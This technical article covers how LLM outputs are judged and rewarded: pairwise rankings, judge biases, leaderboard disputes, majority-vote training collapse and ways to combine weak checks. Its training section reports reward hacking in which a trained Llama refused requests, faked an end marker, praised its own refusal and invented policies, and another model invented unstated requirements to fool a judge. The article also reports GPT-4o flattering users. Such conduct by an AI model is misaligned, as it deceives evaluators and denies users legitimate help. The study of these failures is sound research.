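The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a score r and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

A program then finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If model A wins 70% of its comparisons with model B, their scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in log-odds. The Elo scale, which comes from chess, multiplies log-odds by about 174, so A leads B by about 147 Elo points.

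If B also wins 70% of its comparisons with model C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This lets a ranking cover many models with relatively few comparisons, but the formula assumes that preferences form a consistent order. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with two Llama 3 models as judges. The larger judge chose A over B and B over C, but not A over C, in 7.6% of cases, and the smaller one did so in 10.8%.

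### Training a reward model

The same formula turns comparisons into a reward model. As Lambert describes, developers usually start with a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number. Each training example contains a prompt, the output that someone chose and the one they rejected. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

If the model scores the chosen output one point above the rejected one, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen output one point below, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

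A reward model's scores have no natural zero. The two outputs in a training pair answer the same prompt, so adding five points to the score of every answer to that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore provide no basis for a rule such as "accept anything above 2". The training loop described earlier avoids this problem by subtracting the average score of the answers to each prompt.

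Reward models are most useful where there is no reference answer. *LitBench* (2025) used 43,000 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum to train reward models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Small and open models acting as judges were inaccurate on its test, and only some leading proprietary models were competitive with the trained reward models. Averaging several reward models can help, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that averaging does not remove the errors they share.

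### What a preference leaves out

One output wins a pairwise comparison even when both are bad, so a model can rank highly with mostly wrong answers as long as the other models do worse.

The scale also depends on which models were compared. Many benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked 22 models using different anchors and found that a middling anchor gave more reliable rankings than a very strong or very weak one. This is because the information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. That product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 when one side wins 95% of the time, so it takes about five such lopsided comparisons to learn as much as from one even match.

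### Position, length, style and self-preference

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described three biases that researchers still study: judges favor an answer because of its position, because it is long, or because they wrote it themselves.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the effect of presentation order by having four judges compare 12 models with a fixed opponent in both orders. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one model the difference was 25 points. The median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so presentation order alone could produce a gain of that size. Only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled for it.

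The favored position varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries in which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its choice when the order changed. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and a much weaker preference for the second position. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when the two answers are close in quality.

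The standard correction for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. This treats both sides equally but doesn't recover the information lost to the bias, so a strongly biased judge still makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose model A would win 70% of comparisons without the bias, and being shown first adds 2 to a model's log-odds of winning. A then wins 95% of the time when shown first and 24% when shown second, which averages to 59%. Developers can also train the judge to be less sensitive to order, which *DIAL* (2026) distinguishes from correcting its verdicts afterwards.

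Length and tone also affect LLM judges' verdicts. Tripathi and colleagues had a model rewrite the losing answer in each pair to be wordier, more assertive or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. Each kind of rewriting changed about 35% of the verdicts. Human voters have style preferences too, but *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found, using votes from a public leaderboard, that seven LLM judges all responded differently than people did to length, bold text and creativity.

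Style control corrects for this by adding measurable features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ + β·d)))

Here d could be the difference in length, for example, and the program estimates β and the scores together from the votes. If extra length is worth 0.4 in log-odds, the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time, and the formula attributes those extra wins to length. But it can only adjust for features that someone has measured, and it can't separate a preference for extra words from a preference for the useful detail in them.

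Self-preference is harder to measure, because a judge may choose its own answer simply because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing the judge's scores with those of stronger judges. A judge may also choose its own answer because it can't solve the problem, in which case another model's answer would mislead it just as easily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this using models of similar ability. Measured self-preference fell by 98.8% on MATH-500, but on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 7 of 11 models still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

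*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. If so, hiding the models' names won't remove the bias. A judge from a different model family is a better choice, though it may still favor text that resembles its own.

### A leaderboard built on votes

The best-known use of pairwise preference is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, and the votes produce a ranking similar to the one in chess (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). There is no answer key, so the ranking measures what visitors prefer on their own prompts.

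*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized the site for letting some companies, notably Meta, Google and Amazon, test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. The Bradley–Terry calculation assumes nobody has selected the results this way. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

Arena replied that any provider could test private versions and that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between them. It calculated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

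These figures describe different situations. If 50 versions are identical, only luck separates their scores. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of the 50 should come out about 14 points too high. This is close to Arena's figure, and fresh votes do remove it. For the best of ten versions to gain 100 points, their scores would have to vary with a standard deviation of about 65 points. With 3,000 votes per version, voting noise can't produce that much variation, so voters would have to like some versions much more than others, and fresh votes would confirm that advantage.

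Whether the advantage is legitimate depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. LMArena considered it good when testing helps companies build models that millions of people prefer. But in April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized for human preference. LMArena's operators said in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the publicly released version to the site. The votes for the customized version may have been genuine, but they were for a different model from the one people could download.

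Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, still allows every provider to test several private versions. A score based on votes from before a model's release stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A provider that gets early access to the leaderboard must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. These rules address lucky scores and substituted models, but a provider can still choose the version that voters find most appealing.

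### Pairwise judgments and single grades

The usual ranking of signals puts a grade for each output above a preference between two. Anand and Tripathi and colleagues tested both methods, as did Landesberg (2026) in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, but their results conflict.

| Measurement | Pairwise | Single grades |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reliability with one judge (Anand) | 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
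| Verdicts changed by a rewrite in a different style (Tripathi and colleagues) | 35% | 9% |
| Ties between equally good answers (Tripathi and colleagues) | 2% to 7% | 85% to 93% |
| Share of possible gain, best of two answers (Landesberg) | 61% | 21% |
| Share of possible gain, best of four, GPT-4.1-mini (Landesberg) | 12% | 26% |
| Share of possible gain, best of four, GPT-5 (Landesberg) | 69% | 80% |

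Anand's measure of reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between models, as opposed to one judge's tastes, when the number of test questions is unlimited:

ceiling = variance between models / (variance between models + variance from judges ranking models differently)

More questions can't raise this ceiling, because a judge that happens to favor one model will favor it on new questions too. The pairwise figure comes from only 11 models, and Anand contrasts it with ceilings of 0.60 to 0.80 for single grades. That range rises to 0.80 to 0.93 when the panel includes only current judges. The lower bound for pairwise judging is 0.82 when the oldest models are left out, so the advantage over single grades may be small.

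Judges can agree closely and still be wrong, for example when they all favor assertive answers and rank them higher. Pairwise judging can therefore be both more consistent and more easily swayed by irrelevant features, as the table suggests.

Tripathi and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from instructions with three formatting rules that a program could check. When a response broke one or two of the rules but sounded assertive, pairwise judges became much worse at choosing the response that followed all three, while single grades stayed about as accurate. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, also found pairwise judging more vulnerable than single grading to examples designed to mislead the judge. They had the judge assess each output separately before comparing the two, which reduced the bias and beat single grading on ordinary questions.

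Comparisons also exaggerate small differences. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two judges assess 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On a ten-point scale, the average grades within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of repeated verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 repetitions to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability.

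These results support single grades when the task has a stated standard, such as a format or a correct answer, and comparisons when the outputs are open-ended and no standard separates them. But the studies mostly used one overall grade, not the separate yes-or-no criteria of a good rubric. Better grading instructions can also narrow the gap. Anand's ceiling for single grades rose from 0.62 to 0.80 when grading used the original scale, instructions and reference answers of MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. So the evidence doesn't show whether pairwise judgments are better or worse than a well-built rubric.

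### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Landesberg studied a narrower use, picking the best of several answers. GPT-5 graded four answers to each of 5,000 Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, which many developers would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

The overall figure is higher because some prompts get better answers from every model. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's grades and 81% of the variance in the labels. Agreeing that one prompt has better answers than another doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer with the highest grade achieved only 21% of the possible gain over picking at random. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82, but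 the judge was no better at telling the original four answers apart.

Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, and 67% of the pairs tied. Landesberg then had it compare 7,000 pairs directly. Where its grades had tied but the labels favored one answer, it picked that answer 78.5% of the time, so it could often tell apart answers it had graded the same. Yagubyan's pairs show the opposite risk, which is that a judge that has to choose will pick a winner even when the answers differ little.

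The gain from direct comparison disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt. Comparing all six pairs gave worse results than grading each answer once and used more than twice as many tokens. The test covered only 100 prompts with GPT-4.1-mini and 40 with GPT-5, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a developer who plans to choose among four answers should test the judge on sets of four.

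*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. A judge model sees two attempts at a task and grades each on a 20-point scale. The software then averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of recording only the most likely one. Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 16, and the other a 55% chance of a 15 and a 45% chance of a 14. The most likely grade is 15 for both, but the averages are 15.4 and 14.55, so the first attempt wins.

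With ordinary grades, 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, were ties. Increasing the scale from its coarsest setting to 20 levels raised the share of pairs that the judge ordered correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining three criteria brought it to 78.3%.

To choose among many attempts, the software first arranges them in a random ring and compares neighbors, so that each attempt is shown once first and once second. It then compares every attempt with the few that did best. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed for every pair. In April 2026, Kwok and colleagues reported that choosing among five attempts this way raised an agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 86.4%.

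The method rescales the averages to between 0 and 1, then puts them into the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example above, the first attempt gets a 51% chance of being better. Even a perfect score against the lowest possible one gives only 73%, so these numbers are useful for ranking but aren't realistic probabilities. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) criticizes the method because many scores are tightly clustered and many gaps between the top two attempts are very small. It also points out that a record of an agent's actions may not show the final state of the computer. Finer grades can't supply that evidence, so the paper's own system runs checks on what the agent delivered.

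### Training a model to win comparisons

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a judge supplies the reward for training another model. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the oracle and trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. They then used each judge to train a separate model, and the oracle also scored that model's outputs.

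With the judges that answered immediately, the training reward kept rising while the oracle's scores eventually fell. With the reasoning judges, the oracle's scores rose too, but when the researchers read the outputs of one of the trained models, a small Llama, they found that it had learned to fool both its training judge and the oracle. It refused the request, inserted a marker suggesting that its response had ended, and then added a note praising the refusal. It also invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The trick still worked after the oracle's instructions were rewritten to warn about it.

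The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each model's outputs with a fixed opponent's, the small Llama model scored 89.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and not far below OpenAI's o3.

The judge that trained this model graded one output at a time. Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama model with a judge that compared outputs in pairs, which took about six times as long. The second model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the benchmark's hard prompts, compared with the first model's 39.1% on the hard prompts. The judges also differed in size, so the method of judging may not explain the whole difference.

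The second model exploited the comparison by adding requirements that the user had never stated and that its own output met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and mark the other output down for not meeting them. These scores already included style control, but it did not measure invented requirements. Before training began, the pairwise judge had agreed with the oracle on 94.8% of test pairs, but those pairs came from ordinary models that had not learned to deceive it.

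## Heuristics: length, format, agreement and user clicks

Length is only one of the easily measured heuristics that developers use to estimate quality. A bad output can score well on any of them.

| Heuristic | What it measures | A bad output that scores well |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of words | A page of filler |
| Format | Whether the output has a certain layout, such as a boxed answer | A wrong answer in a box |
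| Keywords | Whether certain terms appear | A sentence that just lists the terms |
| Word overlap | Share of a reference answer's words that the output contains | "Do not take the tablets with food", when the reference is "Take the tablets with food" |
| Agreement | How many of the model's own answers to a question match | A common mistake |
| Stated confidence | How sure the model claims to be when asked | A mistake that the model rates as 95% certain |
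| Internal confidence | The probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote | A stock phrase |
| User reactions | Ratings, clicks and return visits | Flattery |

### Rejecting without accepting

A heuristic can safely reject outputs if it checks for a feature that every good output must have. For example, every good sales memo must name all four regions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 memos are good, and a program that looks for the region names passes all the good ones and 560 of the 800 bad ones. It discards 240 bad memos, so a stronger scorer has about a quarter fewer to score. But only 26% of the memos that pass are good, which is not much more than the 20% before filtering.

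Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when a cheap check can decide alone. They start with a calibrated score, so that, for example, 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct. The best policy then rejects outputs below one threshold, accepts those above a higher one, and sends the rest to an expensive check. For the cheap check to be useful, its scores also need to be close to 0 or 1 much of the time. If 20% of memos are good, a check that gives every memo 0.2 is calibrated but useless. Most heuristics can justify scores near 0 but not near 1. For example, an empty file is almost certainly a bad memo, but no word count shows that a memo is almost certainly good.

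Their algorithm also sends the expensive check a small random share of the outputs it would otherwise have accepted or rejected. A heuristic's rejections are worth sampling in the same way, because a rule such as "at least 150 words" will eventually discard an excellent 140-word memo.

In training, a heuristic should be an additional condition for the reward, never an alternative way to earn it. If an output has to name the regions and also pass a real check, the heuristic can't add any false positives. The faulty arithmetic verifier offered an alternative by accepting anything that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report 0.6% accuracy after training with it, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When the verifier instead accepted anything that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%.

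### Agreement among a model's own samples

Agreement is the most studied heuristic because it needs no reference answer. It relies on questions having many wrong answers but only one right one, so correct answers should match more often than wrong ones.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement as a training reward. The model answers each question 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and the training program rewards answers that match it. The model trains on the test questions, but without their correct answers. This raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024.

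At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were right even though only 37% of the labels were. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is 7, and in ten attempts the model answers 3 twice, 7 once, and gives a different wrong answer each of the other seven times. The label is 3 because that is the most common answer. The program is wrong to reward both 3s and to give the 7 nothing, but it is right to give the other seven answers nothing, so seven of the ten rewards are right. The model's real answers were similarly scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of the total.

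The model solved about 13% of the problems before training, so a scorer that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time, only about five points below the 92%. In the example, the vote accepts two of the nine wrong answers and rejects the only correct one. Its J is 1 − 2/9 − 1, or −0.22, so training on that question makes the wrong answer more likely. The informative rewards come from the 37% of questions with a correct label, where every reward is right.

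Voting should also help less when wrong answers can't spread across many options. On GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice, the six main models' results ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9, while on MATH-500 the same models gained between 7.0 and 40.3 points. The answer format may not be the only cause, because GPQA-Diamond's science questions also depend more on knowledge, which voting can't supply.

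*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority-vote label can be wrong. The answer the model gives most often may be wrong, or a different answer may win the vote by chance because the sample is small. Taking more samples fixes only the second problem.

### How majority voting collapses

Training on majority votes makes the scattered answers disappear, whether the majority answer is right or wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that each update can multiply the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/β), where β again sets the penalty for departing from the original model. If that factor is 2, an answer with a 20% share grows to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80% in four updates. When they trained a model on a single problem, the majority answer's share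 rose from 13% at the first step to 91% at step 20 and 99.8% at step 50.

In the earlier example, the model might now answer 3 eight times, 7 once and 5 once. The label is still 3, and the only correct reward is the zero for the 5. The share of correct rewards has fallen from 70% to 10%, while the average reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.8. A developer watching the reward would think training was going well.

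He and colleagues observed this on a large scale when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small general model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority votes worked as well as true answers. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy on the test problems fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, slightly below the 0.50 expected from tossing a coin for each reward. Better settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

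The size of the training set explains much of the difference from TTRL's results. In 600-step runs, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behavior only on those problems, and they measured about half as much drift from the original model with 32 problems as with 512. They also trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong, and scores on other tests still rose. Small-scale training therefore looks safe, but correct labels can't explain all of the gain.

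Taking more samples made the collapse happen sooner. Runs with 32 samples per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. A larger sample makes the vote more reliable, but it also strengthens the push toward the winning answer. Only evidence from outside the model can correct a wrong answer that wins the vote, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets that evidence from software tools.

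Rewards based on internal confidence failed in other ways. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an output, so longer answers scored lower. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a 10-word answer scores 0.35 and a 100-word answer scores 0.00003. The model learned to write answers that were too short. Two other rewards averaged a measure of confidence over the output, which removed the penalty for length, but the model then padded its answers with repetition because repeated text is easy to predict.

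Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi cite *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which three models trained on majority votes lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned only 0.7%, although average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Tracking each problem in a small labeled set would reveal such losses.

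### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o rollback

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

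Adding a signal can do this even if the existing one doesn't change. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering reply scores 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. Raising that share to 40% reverses what the model learns, because the flattering reply then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

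OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked flattery. A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it, but the test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it was likely to miss the same faults as the new reward. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to letting such concerns block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

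User ratings fit the reject-only rule fairly well. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up may only mean that the user enjoyed the reply. In its first statement, copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Developers can use thumbs-down ratings to find replies to review without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up. They need to review these replies because people also dislike accurate bad news.

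### When random rewards seem to work

A model's scores can improve even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500.

| Outputs that earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the original model's majority vote | 27.1 |
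| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half of all outputs | 21.4 |
| Anything with a boxed answer | 13.8 |

A random reward has a J of 0, so it can't teach the model which answers are correct. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

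Researchers have proposed three explanations. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much each update can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a word with a probability of 0.9 reaches the limit when it falls to 0.72, but it can rise to 1 without reaching it. Random pushes up and down would cancel out without clipping, but clipping leaves a net push toward what the model already tends to write.

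Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write its reasoning as Python code, although it can't run the code. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If those rates stayed the same, using code in every answer would add 11.5 points to accuracy, so the shift to code can explain at most about half of the gain.

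The second explanation is contamination: the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

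The third explanation is the strength of the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes outputs less varied, which would help a model whose most likely answers are already good. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of logic task, and the model almost never wrote code.

A newer result suggests that the effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training in which each prompt combined a mathematics instruction with a string of random tokens instead of a question. The accuracy of a version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The training prompts contained no real problems, so the models can't have learned solutions from them. This doesn't rule out contamination on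 other tests. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

The untrained model's score understated what it could do. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, a bigger gain than random rewards produced. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt.

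A weak signal needs the same kind of comparison. The developer should repeat the training with a random reward and with a reward for format alone, use models from several families, and test them on questions written after the models were trained. In the table, rewarding true answers gained 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards, and rewarding majority votes gained 27.1, only 5.7 more than random rewards. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) includes a format control and reports that majority voting raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on multiplication from 79% to about 95%, well above the result of rewarding format alone.

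Results for TTRL on other model families conflict. Shao and colleagues tried it on ten models and found consistent gains for Qwen but often none for the others, while Zuo and colleagues report a 15.1-point gain on MATH-500 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A developer who wants to use majority votes should therefore run these controls on the model they plan to train.

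## Combining several weak signals into one score

A developer without a strong signal for a task can often get several weak ones, such as a judge's grade, a reward model's score and agreement among samples. A combined score can be much more accurate than any of these signals alone, as long as they don't have the same errors on the same outputs.

The classic argument for this is the jury theorem of Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose five voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Their majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

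10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

By Condorcet's jury theorem, if eleven independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. If five independent voters are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right just 32% of the time.

### Three checks and three rules

Suppose three independent checks each accept 20% of bad outputs and reject 10% of good ones. A developer can accept an output if all three checks accept it, if at least two do, or if any one does. If all three must accept, only 0.8% of bad outputs pass (0.2³), but only 72.9% of good ones do (0.9³).

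| Rule | False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check on its own | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 53% |
| All three accept | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.72 | 96% |
| At least two accept | 10.4% | 2.8% | 0.87 | 70% |
| At least one accepts | 48.8% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 34% |

The last column assumes that one output in five is correct.

Requiring an output to pass all three checks suits decisions in which accepting a bad output does more harm than losing a good one, such as choosing an answer to submit. It is often the safer rule for training rewards too, although losing 27% of the correct answers is a serious drawback on hard questions. The majority rule suits measurement because it has the highest J, so a true gap of ten points between two models shrinks only to 8.7. Accepting an output that passes any one check works as a filter before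 an expensive check, since it removes about half of the bad outputs and loses one good output in a thousand.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the strictest kind of filter, in which a single negative verdict removes a task. Before training Beam, a large open-weight model built mainly for coding, the company had a language model check candidate programming tasks against three criteria, including whether a trivial solution could pass the tests. The model checked each criterion in three separate calls. If each of the nine calls independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a good task, the filter would discard 37% of good tasks. The real loss is probably smaller, because repeated calls to one model tend to make the same mistakes. Losing many good tasks is acceptable when a company has far more candidates than it needs.

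### Weights from log-odds

A majority vote counts every check equally, which wastes information if some are more reliable than others. If the checks err independently, each verdict multiplies the odds that the output is correct by a fixed factor:

- acceptance: (1 − false negative rate) / false positive rate
- rejection: false negative rate / (1 − false positive rate)

For the checks above, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 4.5 and a rejection by 0.125. If one output in five is correct, the odds start at 0.25. After two acceptances and one rejection, they are 0.25 × 4.5 × 4.5 × 0.125 = 0.63, which is a probability of 39%. An output that two of the three checks accept is then more likely to be wrong than right. If four outputs in five were correct, the same three verdicts would give a probability of 91%.

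Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each verdict adds a weight to the score. A check's acceptance and its rejection can have very different weights. A strict rule that accepts 1% of bad outputs and rejects 40% of good ones multiplies the odds that an output is good by 60 when it accepts, but only by about 0.4 when it rejects. This is why it helps to keep an answer-matching rule's acceptances and use a model to recheck its rejections.

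### How a sum lets one signal buy off the others

Designers of training rewards often choose weights by hand and add up scores instead of verdicts. The reward for the sales memo, for example, could be the plain average of a program's verdict on the figures, a rubric grade and a reward model's score, each from 0 to 1.

| Memo | Figures | Rubric grade | Reward model | Average | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
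| Plain, with the right total | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Polished and padded, with the wrong total | 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 |

The padded memo has the higher average score because its gains on the two easily inflated signals outweigh its failure on the third, which is harder to inflate. Training on that average then pushes the model towards polish and padding, much as user ratings may have pushed GPT-4o towards flattery.

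If the check on figures is a veto, an output that fails it scores zero, however well it does on the other signals. A weighted sum can guarantee that failing outputs rank below passing ones only if the check's weight is greater than all the other weights combined and the other scores have fixed limits. A reward model's raw score has no fixed limits, so a high enough score could outweigh any check.

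A veto protects only the quality that its check tests. The model can still raise its score by padding a memo that has the right total. A veto also makes the check's false negatives final. If the check rejects 35% of good outputs, no other signal can bring them back, so vetoes suit checks that rarely reject good work.

### Sending unclear cases to a stronger check

A cascade uses cheap checks to settle the clear cases and a stronger check for the rest. Suppose the three checks score 1,000 outputs, 200 of them correct. The developer accepts the 152 outputs that all three accept, rejects the 722 that one or none accepts, and asks a person to review the 125 that exactly two accept. If the person is always right, the cascade accepts 194 correct outputs and 6 incorrect ones. It has the 0.8% false positive rate of the unanimous rule and the 2.8% false negative rate of the majority rule, but a person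 has to review one output in eight.

The two-threshold policy of Kiyani and colleagues does the same with a continuous score, and the costs determine the thresholds. In a simplified version, suppose that a strong check costs $1, a wrong acceptance costs $20 and a wrong rejection costs $5. If an output is correct with probability p, accepting it costs $20 × (1 − p) on average and rejecting it costs $5 × p. Rejecting is cheapest when p is below 0.2, accepting is cheapest when p is above 0.95, and running the strong check is cheapest in between.

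Few weak checks are calibrated well enough for this calculation, so the algorithm learns its thresholds as it goes. Suppose the developer will accept 15% of wrong outputs. Whenever the strong check finds a wrong output, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold by 0.85 of a step if the output's score was above it, and lowers it by 0.15 of a step if not. These moves cancel when 15% of wrong outputs score above the threshold. The method requires no assumptions about the questions or the quality of the weak check. However, it controls only the average error rate, so the rate on one topic could be far higher.

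On small Sudoku puzzles, where the system checked each digit the model proposed, the policy solved 43.1% of the puzzles with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. Using the strong check every time solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks per puzzle, and using only the weak check solved 33.6%. The policy saved fewer strong checks on the hardest MATH problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. It solved 60% of those problems with about 2 strong checks per problem, while using the strong check every time solved 63.5% with 2.8.

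The choice of cases for the strong check also matters in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models that learn from their own majority votes. In that study, using true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

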